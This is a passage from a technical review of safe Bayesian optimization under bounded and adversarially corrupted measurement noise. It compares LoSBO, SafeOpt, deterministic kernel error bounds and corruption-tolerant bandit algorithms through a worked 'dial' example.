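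A better estimate can't remove it either. Suppose the true margin is 1 − x and the dial's gauge, which has an error limit of E = 0.1, always reads 0.1 too low, so it shows 0.9 − x. A machine with margin 0.8 − x and a gauge that always reads 0.1 too high would give the same readings, and that machine is unsafe beyond x = 0.8. Both margin functions satisfy the norm bound of 2 and the slope limit of 2. An algorithm that guarantees safety for every pattern of noise within E must therefore stop at 0.8 on either machine.

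The floor is a worst case, though, because any spread in repeated readings of one action narrows the interval. The value f(x) must lie between the highest reading minus E and the lowest reading plus E. *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Scharnhorst, Maddalena and colleagues, 2021) points out that one reading E too high and another E too low determine f(x) exactly. If the noise is uniform between −E and E, the average width after n readings is 4E/(n + 1), which shrinks faster than the error of an average does. Eight such readings on the dial give an average half-width of 0.022, and the interval is certain to contain the true margin.

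Noise that seldom comes near its limit reduces the half-width less. If the gauge's errors almost always stay below 0.01 but the operator can only guarantee a limit of 0.1, the readings hardly spread and the half-width stays above 0.09.

### Certifying actions from single readings

Fiedler and colleagues built a safe exploration algorithm on the single-reading interval. They call it LoSBO, for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization. It is SafeOpt with a different safety test: after a reading y at a certified action x, LoSBO certifies every action x′ for which

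y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The safety proof keeps its three inequalities, with y − E in place of the lower confidence bound:

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

LoSBO never takes an unsafe action if the slope limit, the noise limit and the seed set are correct, so its safety guarantee has no failure probability δ. The noise limit applies to each reading separately, so the guarantee holds however many actions there are and whether or not earlier noise influenced the choice of action. The guarantee also doesn't depend on the norm bound B.

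Suppose the operator of the dial runs LoSBO with the gauge that always reads 0.1 too low. The first reading is 0.9, so the margin at x = 0 is at least 0.8, and LoSBO certifies positions up to 0.4. The reading there is 0.5, which extends the safe set by another 0.2. SafeOpt took the same steps with a half-width of 0.2 and approached the same end point, 0.8, but it needed eight readings for the first step, while LoSBO needs one. With a perfect gauge LoSBO would approach 0.9, and with a gauge that always reads 0.1 too high it would approach 1 but never pass it.

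The idea is much older than safe Bayesian optimization. In set-membership identification, engineers keep every model that fits the data within the noise limit, rather than picking the most likely one. Fiedler and colleagues credit Milanese and Novara (2004) with popularizing the version with a slope limit. Each reading y places a cone under f that slopes down from a tip at y − E. The lower bound at an action is the height of the highest cone there. LoSBO's safe set consists of the seeds and every action where a cone reaches h or higher.

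Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers can justify these two limits in ways that don't work for a norm bound. A slope limit, for example, might come from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. It can't come from trial measurements on the machine, because those would already have to be safe.

The test needs a limit only on upward noise, because safety fails only if a reading is too high. Fiedler and colleagues also note that the proof still works if the upper and lower noise limits differ or change over time, or if a rule other than a constant slope bounds how far f can fall over a given distance.

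LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to choose what to measure. The confidence multiplier affects only how well LoSBO explores, so the user can tune it freely, even during a run. But Sui and colleagues' proof that SafeOpt reaches the best reachable action no longer applies, because the proof requires the same intervals to guide both safety and exploration. If a small multiplier makes an upper bound too low, LoSBO may not classify an action as an expander and may never measure it. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some contrived cases, but didn't observe this in their experiments.

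A certified action may have a margin close to zero, so the gauge may read below the threshold even though the action is safe. If such a false alarm triggers an emergency stop, the user may prefer to use 2E instead of E in the test. Every newly certified action then has f(x′) ≥ h + E, so no reading there can fall below h. This also satisfies Stenger and colleagues' stricter constraint on the noisy value. The seed actions need the extra margin too. With the gauge that reads 0.1 too low, exploration of the dial then ends at 0.7 instead of 0.8.

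### LoSBO against SafeOpt

Fiedler and colleagues compared LoSBO with Real-β-SafeOpt, their name for SafeOpt with the multiplier from Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis. They drew 100 random functions of one variable with RKHS norm 10 and ran each algorithm 10,000 times on each function, with 20 measurements per run. The noise was uniform between −0.01 and 0.01.

Real-β-SafeOpt used the correct norm and noise scale, with δ = 0.01. LoSBO used a constant multiplier of 2 and a noise limit of 0.02, chosen to avoid false alarms. Both algorithms used a slope limit 10 percent above the computed one. The score is how far the value of the final recommended action exceeds the threshold, as a percentage of the best possible value.

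| | SafeOpt, multiplier 2 | Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 20 | LoSBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that did not start | 1.93% | 3.16% | 30.40% | 68.34% | 0.018% |
| Runs with a safety violation | 3.95% | 0.859% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, for the worst function | 28.62% | 13.38% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Final score | 88.75% | 88.76% | 82.45% | 76.69% | 90.90% |

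(The 28.62 percent matches the earlier result for normal noise, so the columns may not all refer to the same noise.)

The results in the table depend strongly on the norm bound. If the bound is too large by a factor of two, more than two thirds of the runs never start. If it is too small by a factor of four, more than 13 percent of the runs on the worst function are unsafe, although the algorithm's guarantee allows at most 1 percent. LoSBO avoids both problems and gets the highest score.

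However, these results provide little evidence about how LoSBO performs under substantial noise. The error floor was negligible because LoSBO's lower bound at a measured action was never more than 0.03 below the true value, while a function of norm 10 can reach values up to 10 with this kernel. Some of LoSBO's lead probably also comes from its small multiplier, which would be risky in SafeOpt.

In further tests, Fiedler and colleagues gave the algorithms a wrong kernel. When the kernel's length scale was four times too long, Real-β-SafeOpt violated the safety constraint in a substantial share of runs. (They report 12.57 percent of all runs but 9.43 percent for the worst function, which can't both be right.) LoSBO's safety doesn't depend on the kernel, although its exploration does.

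LoSBO, like SafeOpt, has to check actions on a grid, which is impractical beyond about three dimensions. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB avoids the grid. Given a reading y, all actions within a ball of radius (y − E − h)/L around the measured action are certified safe, and LoS-GP-UCB searches each ball for the highest upper confidence bound. In one dimension it did slightly worse than LoSBO but better than Real-β-SafeOpt. In two, six and ten dimensions, Fiedler and colleagues compared it only with random search.

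### Kernel intervals that hold with certainty

LoSBO judges an action by one reading at a time. A user who does trust a norm bound can combine readings and still get intervals that are certain. If no noise term exceeds E, the noise part of the earlier error split is at most E times the sum of the sizes of the weights, so

|f(x) − μ_t(x)| ≤ B·σ̃_t(x) + E·Σ|w_i(x)|

for all actions and all rounds.

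After one reading at x = 0 on the dial, with λ = 0.01, this half-width is 0.12. After eight readings it is 0.102, and it never falls more than negligibly below the floor of 0.1. The interval with the multiplier from Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis becomes narrower than this one at the 33rd reading, and its half-width is 0.02 after 1,000 readings.

*Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise* (Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones, 2020) proves bounds of this kind for kernel regression and support vector regression. Its version of support vector regression chooses the function of smallest norm that passes within E of every reading. Both bounds compare the model with the function that passes exactly through the readings, and both require that no action be measured more than once.

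A new reading can widen the bound, because interpolation weights can be large. Suppose the operator of the dial predicts the margin at x = 1 by drawing a straight line through two readings. With readings at 0 and 0.4, the weights are −1.5 and 2.5, so the noise can shift the prediction by 4E = 0.4. With readings at 0 and 0.01, the weights are −99 and 100, and the noise can shift it by 199E = 19.9. In a larger data set, a new reading close to an old one can have a similar effect. Because each interval is certain, the user can intersect the new interval with the old one, which keeps the bound from widening.

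The effect appeared in both of Maddalena and colleagues' experiments. When they increased the number of readings from 20 to 100, the average widths of the two bounds fell from 1.20 and 1.35 to 0.73 and 0.74, but the bounds grew at the ends of the domain. They then tested a function of two variables with 625 readings and a noise limit of 0.5. The average half-width was 2.10 when the readings formed a regular grid and 3.60 when their locations were random. Adding 44 readings along the boundary to the random ones reduced the average half-width to 2.66.

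A safe algorithm can't follow this advice freely, because its readings cluster around the seed set and it usually hasn't yet certified the boundary of the domain.

Scharnhorst and colleagues found the narrowest interval that the two assumptions allow. For each action x they ask how high and how low f(x) can be if f has norm at most B and passes within E of every reading. The question involves infinitely many functions, but the answer depends only on their values at the measured actions and at x. Let c be the list of these values and K₊ the kernel table for the same actions. The lower bound is then the smallest possible last entry of c, subject to

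cᵀ K₊⁻¹ c ≤ B² and |c_i − y_i| ≤ E for every reading.

This is a convex optimization problem, which standard software can solve. The readings need not be independent, the noise may be a constant bias, and the user may repeat an action. The interval at a measured action is never wider than 2E, and new data can never widen the interval at any action.

In the dial example, suppose the gauge that reads 0.1 too low is used to take readings at 0 and 0.4. The margin then lies between 0.8 and 1.0 at 0, and between 0.4 and 0.6 at 0.4. The steepest line that fits is 1 − 1.5x, which reaches zero at 0.667, so the method certifies up to that point. LoSBO certifies only up to 0.6 from the same readings, because it doesn't use the fact that f is a straight line. With more readings, both methods eventually certify up to 0.8.

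In a test with 100 readings of a function of two variables and E = 1, the average width of the optimal interval along one slice was 8.93 for readings on a grid and 18.96 for readings at random locations. A simpler closed-form bound gave average widths of 21.13 and 34.62. The optimal interval takes more computing time because the lower and upper bounds each require an optimization for every action of interest, and each optimization problem grows with the number of readings.

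### Limiting the energy of the noise

Lahr, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise*, replace the limit on each reading with a limit W on the energy of the noise, which is the sum of the squared errors over all readings. If no error exceeds E, the energy of n readings is at most nE², so a limit on each reading implies a limit on the energy. The reverse isn't true. With 100 readings and E = 0.1, the energy limit is 1, which would allow a single reading to be off by 1.0 if all the others were exact. (A corruption budget, the subject of the next section, limits the sum of the errors' sizes instead of their squares.)

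Their half-width has the familiar form of a multiplier times the posterior deviation:

√(B² + W/λ − yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y) · σ_λ(x).

The quantity ‖f‖² + (noise energy)/λ can be at most B² + W/λ. Any combination of f and noise that explains the readings makes this quantity at least yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y. The multiplier depends on the difference between these two bounds, which limits how far f(x) can be from the estimate.

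The result holds for every positive λ. Lahr and colleagues prove that choosing the best λ separately for each action's upper and lower bounds gives the narrowest interval possible under the two limits. A user may choose λ after seeing the data, because the intervals for all values of λ hold simultaneously with certainty. Setting λ = E² and W = nE² gives a bound that Hashimoto and colleagues published in 2022, which is therefore valid but usually not the narrowest.

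Finding the best λ requires searching over only one number, which is far easier than solving the convex problem of Scharnhorst and colleagues, and the bound is valid even if the search stops early. Lahr and colleagues criticize the convex problem because it must be solved to optimality before the result is valid. That criticism applies to the original form, but Scharnhorst and colleagues also give a dual form, for which any feasible solution gives a valid, if wider, bound.

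When each reading really does obey the limit E, the energy limit throws information away. Consider n readings at almost the same action. An energy limit of nE² puts f(x) within

√(E² − s²)

of their average, where s² is the mean squared deviation of the readings from that average. For uniform noise, s² approaches E²/3, so the half-width settles at about 0.82·E. The limit on each reading would let the interval shrink towards zero for the same data. If the errors are all equal, s is zero and both methods give the floor E.

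The floor arises because the energy limit grows with n. If the operator knew that the total energy over the run was at most 1, the average of n readings would be within 1/√n of the truth, so more data would help.

Lahr and colleagues model the noise as a fixed function of the action, so their theorem doesn't allow repeated measurements of one action. This restricts SafeOpt, which often returns to an action until its estimate of the value is precise enough. They list repeated measurements as future work.

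### When bounded noise averages out

Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2024), in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, work mainly with random, zero-mean noise. They apply Hoeffding's inequality to the weighted sum of the noise terms, and get the half-width

σ_t(x)·√(B² − c*) + E·√(2 ln(2/δ))·‖w(x)‖.

The second term is the same as in Teutsch and colleagues' bound for fixed actions. In the first term, c* is the part of the norm budget that the readings show f has already used. It is found by a small optimization over all noise values within the limit. Reed and colleagues also give a deterministic version, which replaces the second term with E·Σ|w_i(x)|.

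Suppose all the readings at x = 0 on the dial are 1, and the operator uses δ = 0.05 and λ = 0.0004, following the advice to set √λ well below E. After eight readings, the probabilistic half-width is 0.109 and the deterministic one is 0.113, so assuming random noise barely narrows the interval. After 100 readings, the half-widths are 0.031 and 0.104, respectively.

In Reed and colleagues' benchmarks, the probabilistic bound was much narrower than the others. For a linear system with two state variables, E = 0.1 and a squared exponential kernel, its average error bound summed over both outputs was 0.50, compared with 0.84 for their deterministic bound, 1.45 for Hashimoto's and 5.72 for Abbasi-Yadkori's.

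The last comparison is unfair to Abbasi-Yadkori's bound because Reed and colleagues used a form of it that replaces ln det(I + K/λ) with a much cruder term. For eight readings on the dial with λ = 0.01, the logarithm is 6.7 and the cruder term is at least 700. The cruder term makes small values of λ useless, so they ran the bound with λ slightly above 1, which made the earlier dial interval about four times as wide.

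They also used their intervals to certify the safety of control systems. Here the noise acts on the system itself, so some risk would remain even if f were known exactly. The certificate is a barrier function, which gives each state a nonnegative number that is at least 1 for unsafe states and at most η at the start. If the number rises by at most c per step on average, the chance of reaching an unsafe state within N steps is at most η + cN. Since f is unknown, the average rise must be at most c for every value of f inside the interval, which is easier to achieve when the interval is narrow.

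| Guaranteed probability of staying safe for one step | Probabilistic bound, 95% confidence | Deterministic bound | Hashimoto's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 0.999 | 0.923 | 0.499 |
| Linear system with four state variables | 0.999 | 0.827 | 0.749 |

Over ten steps, the probabilistic bound still guaranteed 99.9 percent for the pendulum, while Hashimoto's bound guaranteed nothing. The one-step certificate from the deterministic bound would guarantee about 23 percent over ten steps, by the formula above. The older sub-Gaussian bounds guaranteed nothing after three steps.

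The 95 percent confidence applies to each action separately, because Reed and colleagues prove only that the interval holds with probability 1 − δ at a given action. The certificate requires the interval to hold at all the actions in a region at once, and taking the largest half-width in the region, as they do, doesn't ensure this. A union bound over a grid would fix most of the problem with a modest increase in the factor √(2 ln(2/δ)), which rises from 2.7 to 4.6 for 1,000 points and δ = 0.05.

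The certificates also rely on deep kernels, which pass the actions through a neural network before comparing them. Reed and colleagues argue, but don't prove, that the norm bound for the ordinary kernel still holds for the deep one.

Reed and colleagues also assume that the data set is collected in advance, so SafeOpt could use their probabilistic bound only in stages, like the other fixed-action bounds. Their deterministic bound does not have this restriction.

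### Whether worst-case intervals are too conservative

Deterministic intervals are usually criticized for wasting data, and an experiment by Lahr and colleagues supports this criticism. They drew random functions of norm 1, added independent noise that never exceeded 0.01, and compared the total area between the upper and lower bounds for 1 to 1,000 readings, averaged over 1,000 runs. With few readings, the energy-based intervals were much narrower than the 99 percent intervals from Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis. After a certain number of readings, the energy-based intervals stopped improving noticeably, and the probabilistic intervals became narrower than them.

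Lahr and colleagues reply that the shrinking intervals may be misleading, because they are valid only if the noise has mean zero and is conditionally independent. In the dial example, suppose the gauge always reads 0.1 too high and the operator takes 1,000 readings at each position. SafeOpt's half-width is then about 0.02, but the interval at x = 0 runs from 1.08 to 1.12 and misses the true margin of 1. Exploration continues until the reading falls to 0.02, which happens at x = 1.08, in the unsafe region. More data would make this worse. The deterministic interval at x = 0 runs from 1.0 to 1.2, which just contains the true margin, and exploration stops at x = 1.

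This reply is convincing for a small E but not for a large one. LoSBO is certain to expand from a seed only if the seed's value is more than 2E above the threshold. On the dial, E = 0.5 and the seed's value is 1 above the threshold, which is exactly 2E, so a gauge that always reads 0.5 too low would keep the operator from ever moving.

The operator can also treat part of the noise as arbitrary and the rest as independent. Suppose the manufacturer guarantees a calibration error of at most 0.02, and the remaining noise is independent, has mean zero and never exceeds 0.08 in magnitude. The calibration error shifts an average by at most 0.02, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to the rest. For 100 readings and δ = 0.05, the half-width is 0.02 + 0.022, or about 0.042, compared with 0.1 if all the noise is treated as arbitrary. With more readings, the half-width approaches 0.02, the bound on the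 calibration error.

### When a reading exceeds the limit

LoSBO has no protection against a reading that is too high by more than E. If the gauge glitches at x = 0.4 and shows 5.6 instead of 0.6, LoSBO calculates that the margin is at least 5.5 and certifies every position up to 3.15, although positions beyond 1 are unsafe. The safe set never shrinks, so later readings can't undo this. If the estimate were an average of eight readings, the same glitch would have raised it by about 0.6.

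Near the edge of the safe region, a much smaller error is enough to make LoSBO certify an unsafe position. At x = 0.8, where the true margin is 0.2, this happens if the noise exceeds its limit by more than 0.2. At x = 0.95, it happens if the excess is more than 0.05. LoSBO tolerates some excess only because the assumed slope limit is twice the true slope. But a reading that is far too low just fails to certify anything.

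In the convex problem of Scharnhorst and colleagues, an error above the limit can leave no function that fits all the readings. The solver then reports that the problem has no solution, which at least warns the user. Scharnhorst and colleagues recommend enlarging the limit and screening the data for outliers. But an error above the limit doesn't always trigger this warning. Suppose the true margin at x = 0 is 1, the limit is 0.1, and two readings there are 1.0 and 1.19. The second reading breaks the limit, but the resulting interval is 1.09 to 1.10, which looks precise and misses the true margin. A constant bias larger than E may never cause a contradiction.

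LoSBO as published doesn't check its limits against the data, but a user could add a check. If both limits are right, two readings taken a distance d apart can't differ by more than 2E + L·d. The user could also measure each action twice and certify only what the lower reading supports, which protects against any single excessive reading. An energy limit, by design, allows one large error as long as the total stays within W.

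The choice of E is therefore critical. Scharnhorst and colleagues warn that new data can invalidate a limit estimated from past data. The same caution applies to limits obtained by sampling from a noise model, which a later section covers.

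## Measurements altered by an adversary

A reading's error may exceed its limit because someone has tampered with a sensor or submitted false ratings. That person may choose the errors based on how the algorithm works. Most research on tampering assumes a limit on the total alteration over a run, rather than on the error in each reading.

### The corruption budget

Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett (2020), in *Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, add an alteration to the standard model. In round t the algorithm observes

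ỹ_t = f(x_t) + ε_t + c_t(x_t),

where ε_t is normal noise and c_t is a function that the adversary picks, knowing f and everything that has happened so far. The corruption budget C limits the sum, over all rounds, of the largest value of |c_t(x)|. A budget of 1 allows one reading to be off by 1, ten readings by 0.1, or a thousand by 0.001. (No single alteration may exceed the known limit on |f|.)

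In this model the algorithm may draw its action at random, and the adversary knows the probabilities but must commit to the alteration c_t before the draw. Bogunovic, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Robust Phased Elimination Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandits*, let the adversary see the action x_t first, and the adversary's budget counts only alterations to readings the algorithm takes. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, call the first kind of adversary weak and the second strong.

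Against SafeOpt, a weak adversary, which must choose its corruption before seeing the current action, is as powerful as a strong one, which sees the action first. SafeOpt chooses nothing at random, so anyone who knows the past readings can work out the next action. For rewards that are linear in d features, Liu and colleagues prove that random choices can reduce the corruption term in the regret from order d·C to order √d·C against a weak adversary, and that no deterministic algorithm can achieve this.

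### Widening the interval

The kernel estimate is a weighted sum of the readings, so the alterations shift it by exactly Σ w_i(x) c_i. This has the same form as the noise part of the error, and the same Cauchy–Schwarz step applies:

|Σ w_i(x) c_i| ≤ (σ_t(x)/√λ)·√(cᵀ K_t (K_t + λI)⁻¹ c),

where c is the list of alterations. The eigenvalues of K_t(K_t + λI)⁻¹ are all below 1, so the last factor is at most the Euclidean length of c. That length is at most the sum of the sizes of the alterations, which is at most C. The interval therefore remains valid if the multiplier grows from β_t to

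β_t + C/√λ.

The added term involves no probability. The bound on the random noise still holds, because the martingale argument allows each action to depend on anything that happened before the reading, including earlier alterations.

After n readings at x = 0 on the dial, the posterior deviation is √(λ/(n + λ)), so the added term contributes about C/√n to the half-width. But each reading has weight 1/(n + λ), so the alterations can move the estimate by at most about C/n. The derivation gives the looser bound because it combines two worst cases that can't occur together. The eigenvalue step is tight only if the adversary spreads the alterations evenly over the readings, while the last step is tight only if the adversary puts the whole budget into a single reading.

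The simpler bound Σ w_i(x) c_i ≤ C·w_max avoids this loss, where w_max is the size of the largest weight at x. The table shows how many readings at x = 0 reduce the half-width to 0.2 with each allowance, for λ = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and the multiplier from Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis.

| Budget C | Readings with C/√λ in the multiplier | Readings with C·w_max added to the half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
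| 0.5 | 29 | 13 |
| 1 | 63 | 17 |
| 5 | 789 | 45 |

The gap between the two allowances is larger away from the data. With C = 1 and eight readings at x = 0, the first allowance at x = 2 is 20 and the second is 0.125. Both allowances shrink to zero at an action that the operator keeps measuring, whereas a limit on each separate reading leaves a floor E.

### Low regret despite corruption

When the budget C is known, Bogunovic and colleagues use the larger multiplier in GP-UCB, which adds a term of order C·√(γ_T·T) to the regret. The algorithm then explores more slowly, even if nobody alters the measurements.

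Their Fast-Slow GP-UCB avoids this by running two copies of the algorithm. In each round it uses the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise. The slow copy therefore receives an expected total of at most C·(1/C) = 1 unit of alteration. With probability at least 1 − δ it receives at most 3 + B₀·ln(1/δ), where B₀ is the limit on |f|, so the allowance it needs doesn't grow with C. The fast copy uses ordinary intervals, which are narrow but may be wrong.

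In its own rounds, the fast copy scores each action by the lower of the two copies' upper bounds, so it never picks an action that the slow copy has ruled out. If the fast copy's upper bound at some action falls below the slow copy's lower bound, this contradiction reveals the corruption, and the algorithm switches permanently to the multiplier with the full C. The regret is of the same order as for GP-UCB when there is no corruption, and corruption increases it by a factor of about 1 + C, ignoring logarithmic factors.

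When the budget C is unknown, the algorithm runs about log₂ T copies and uses copy ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). Every copy with 2^ℓ ≥ C receives little alteration, but which copies these are is unknown because C is. When one copy rules out an action, all the more frequently used copies must drop it too. The regret bound has the same form as that of the fast-slow algorithm with a known budget. Both algorithms rely on the adversary choosing its alterations before the algorithm draws a copy. A strong adversary would see which copy is in use and could then direct the whole budget at a robust one.

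The 2022 algorithm, Robust GP Phased Elimination, tolerates a strong adversary but needs to know C. It works in epochs:

1. It plans the epoch without looking at any of the epoch's readings, by repeatedly choosing the action with the largest posterior deviation. It recomputes the deviation only when det(I + K/λ) has grown by a fixed factor, so the plan contains few distinct actions.
2. It measures each planned action at least a minimum number of times, which is a fixed share of the planned epoch length.
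3. It computes new intervals from this epoch's readings alone and eliminates every action whose upper bound is below the highest lower bound.
4. It doubles the planned length for the next epoch.

The corruption adds C·√u/(u_min·λ) to the multiplier, where u is the number of readings in the epoch and u_min is the smallest number of readings at any planned action. For n repeats of one action with λ = 1, this adds about C/n to the half-width, which is the most that the corruption can shift a plain average.

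The estimator of Bogunovic and colleagues first replaces each reading with the average of all readings of the same action. This doesn't change the estimate, because kernel regression already gives equal weights to repeated readings of one action, though they call the estimator non-standard because of this step. The improvement comes from repeating actions and from a sharper bound on the shift.

For a finite set of actions, the resulting regret is of order √(T·γ_T) + C·γ_T^(3/2), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the budget C no longer multiplies √T. For the squared exponential kernel, the corruption term is C times a power of ln T, and the known lower bound is C times a smaller power. For a Matérn kernel with smoothness 2.5 and two-dimensional actions, the corruption term falls from order C·T^0.64 to C·T^0.43.

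No algorithm can avoid a term proportional to C. The 2020 proof uses two functions with values between −1 and 1, chosen so that every action's value is at least ½ below the maximum on at least one of them. By altering measurements by at most 1 per round, the adversary can make the two functions give identical readings for C rounds, so the algorithm can't tell them apart. Its losses on the two functions add up to at least ½ per round, so over those C rounds it loses at least C/4 on one of them.

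For linear rewards and a strong adversary, Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, achieve regret of order d·√T + d·C, even if the adversary also changes the reward function from round to round. This matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, but the algorithm must know C and isn't computationally efficient for general action sets.

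The 2022 paper also tests the kernel algorithms on a synthetic function and a simulated robot that pushes an object. Each problem had 100 possible actions and ran for 50,000 rounds with budgets of 50 and 100. Ordinary GP-UCB's regret grew linearly under four of the five kinds of alteration on the synthetic function and two of the five on the robot task. Both robust algorithms withstood all five, apart from two runs in which phased elimination settled on an action slightly worse than the best. The 2020 algorithm usually had lower regret than phased elimination, despite its weaker guarantee. Bogunovic and colleagues found the theoretical allowances too conservative and scaled them down, using a factor of 0.1, a change that would void the proof in a safety test.

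### Few alterations of any size

A single alteration, if large enough, exceeds any fixed C. *Robust Bayesian Optimisation with Unbounded Corruptions* (Ezzerg, Bogunovic and Knoblauch, 2025) therefore limits the number of altered readings, T_c, but not the size of the alterations. Its version of kernel regression gives full weight to readings within a set distance of a reference value and progressively less to those further out. The regret grows more slowly than T as long as T_c is at most of order T^(1/4), and without alterations the regret bound matches that of GP-UCB.

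The algorithm needs T_c as an input, and its interval is too wide for safe exploration. The half-width contains the factor √(1 + q(1 + q)), where q is T_c times the largest value of k(x, x), divided by the noise variance. For the dial with a stop at x = 2, a single altered reading makes this factor about 500. Even with a multiplier of 2, which B alone requires, reaching a half-width of 0.2 at x = 0 would take about 250,000 readings.

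A median does far better when the operator can repeat one action. The first stage of the dial plan (with δ = 0.0002) needed the median of 69 readings, where noise puts each reading off by more than 0.2 with probability at most 1/4. If the adversary can alter T_c of the k readings, the median can be off by more than 0.2 only if noise puts at least k/2 − T_c readings that far off. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is at most exp(−2k·(1/4 − T_c/k)²). For the same δ, the operator needs 76 readings to tolerate one alteration of any size, and 105 to tolerate five.

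### Altered readings and the safe set

None of these algorithms has a safety constraint. In safe exploration, raised and lowered readings do different kinds of damage.

An adversary that raises readings can make SafeOpt certify unsafe actions, most easily near the boundary. With eight readings, a half-width of 0.2 and the slope limit of 2, the dial's operator certifies a position beyond 1 only if the average is too high by more than the true margin plus 0.2. If the random noise cancels out, the adversary can raise the eight readings by a total of 6.4 at x = 0.4 without causing this error, but by only 3.2 at x = 0.8 and 2.0 at x = 0.95. GP-UCB with the enlarged multiplier can recover after the adversary uses up its budget, but a safe exploration algorithm may already have taken an unsafe action by then.

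Lowered readings stop the safe set from growing. At x = 0, where the true margin is 1, lowering eight readings by a total of 6.4 brings the lower bound to zero. If the operator continues to 64 readings, the same total lowers the average by only 0.1. An adversary with a finite budget can delay growth but not prevent it, provided that the upper bounds also allow for C, so that SafeOpt still identifies its expanders.

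If C is known, the only change SafeOpt needs is the enlarged half-width. This restores premise 3 of the safety proof, and the rest of the proof stays the same.

Guarding against the adversary requires more readings at every position. For C = 1 and a half-width of 0.2, the operator takes 17 readings at x = 0 instead of 8. Each later position needs the same allowance, even though the adversary can use the budget only once, because the operator can't tell how much of it remains.

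The fast-slow method doesn't reduce this margin. The slow copy gets about n/C of the n readings, and its allowance for corruption is at least 3 units, so its average needs a margin of at least 3C/n, compared with C/n for the average of all n readings. The fast copy can't be used to certify anything, since its intervals may be wrong until a contradiction appears.

### Why an unknown budget defeats the guarantee

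Suppose someone wants to prove that an algorithm, without knowing C, avoids every unsafe action with probability at least 1 − δ, however large C is. Consider two machines. The first is the usual dial with margin 1 − x and an honest gauge. The second has margin −2x, and an adversary alters its gauge so that it gives the same readings as the first. All three premises have to hold for both machines:

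1. **Regularity.** The function −2x has norm 2 and slope 2, so it satisfies the same limits as 1 − x.
2. **Safe start.** The second machine's margin at x = 0 is zero, which just meets the threshold.
3. **Valid intervals.** The readings have the same distribution on both machines, so the interval at x = 0 must allow for a margin of 1 and a margin of 0. More readings don't help, because the adversary can alter those as well.

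The lower bound at x = 0 therefore has to stay at zero, and no other position passes SafeOpt's test.

The argument applies to any algorithm, not just SafeOpt. If an algorithm leaves x = 0 within n readings on the first machine with probability above δ, it does the same on the second, where every other position is unsafe. By then the adversary has altered at most n readings by 1 each, so the guarantee fails for C = n. Unless an algorithm assumes a limit on C, it can use only the actions that the first two premises already prove safe.

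Regret methods avoid this problem because their bounds may include C even if the algorithm doesn't know it. In the method with log₂ T copies, the adversary may mislead the frequently used copies until a more robust copy corrects the mistake, which adds regret that grows with C. A guarantee that must hold in every round has no similar term to allow for mistakes.

Statisticians have found a similar gap between estimates and confidence intervals. In Huber's contamination model, each reading comes from an arbitrary distribution with probability ε and otherwise from a normal distribution centred on the unknown mean. The median estimates this mean with an error of order 1/√n + ε, whether or not one knows ε. But the error bound depends on ε, which one can't determine from the data. When ε is unknown, as *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (2025) puts it, there is "no way to turn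 the estimation error bound" into a valid interval.

Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, show that if the share ε of altered readings is known only to be at most 5 percent, the shortest valid confidence interval has a length of order 1/√(ln n) + 1/√(ln(1/ε)). Even with clean data, the length shrinks only like 1/√(ln n), so halving it takes n⁴ readings instead of n, for example 100 million instead of 100. This happens because altering a small share of readings can make a normal distribution look almost exactly like one centred elsewhere, with differences only in the far tails.

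In *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026) extend this result to a mean with d components, proving a similar rate and giving evidence that such sets are also hard to compute. In *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, Wang, Chai and Gao (2026) study a weaker adversary that shifts readings without seeing their noise. Not knowing ε still makes intervals longer, and if the noise variance is also unknown, no valid interval can shrink faster than n^(−1/8). At that rate, halving the length takes 256 times as many readings.

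An operator may do better to assume the largest plausible ε than to adapt to the actual ε. Luo and Gao dismiss this option because the interval then stops shrinking, but safety depends on how wide the interval is compared with the margin. Their error bound for the median is about 2.6·(1.36/√n + ε) standard deviations of the noise. With normal noise of standard deviation 0.1, ε = 0.05 and 100 readings at x = 0, the bound is about 0.05, and more readings cannot reduce it below about 0.013. Both values are small compared with the margin of 1. Assuming a fixed ε only works if the operator can defend the 5 percent limit.

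### Limits on total violation

Recent work on constrained bandits gives guarantees for an unknown amount of corruption, but they cover the total violation over a run. Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026), in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, study a finite set of K actions. The constraints themselves, not just the readings, may change from round to round, so an action can be safe in one round and unsafe in the next. Their corruption measure, C, is how far the average constraint values stray from a fixed reference over the whole run.

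Mannor and colleagues (2009) showed that if constraints can change arbitrarily, no algorithm can keep both the regret and the total violation growing more slowly than T. Stradi and colleagues therefore let both grow with C. If the algorithm receives the constraint values of all actions after each round, the regret and the violation are each of order √T + C. If it receives only the values for the action it took, the violation is still of order √T + C, but the regret rises to order √T + C·√T. Neither case requires C as an input. An algorithm from 2025 achieved order √T + C for both quantities with the more limited feedback, but its C also counted changes in the losses.

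The total violation includes only positive amounts, so a safe round can't offset an unsafe one. Within a round, however, the measure averages over the algorithm's random choice of action, so a strategy that mixes a safe action with an unsafe one can count as having no violation.

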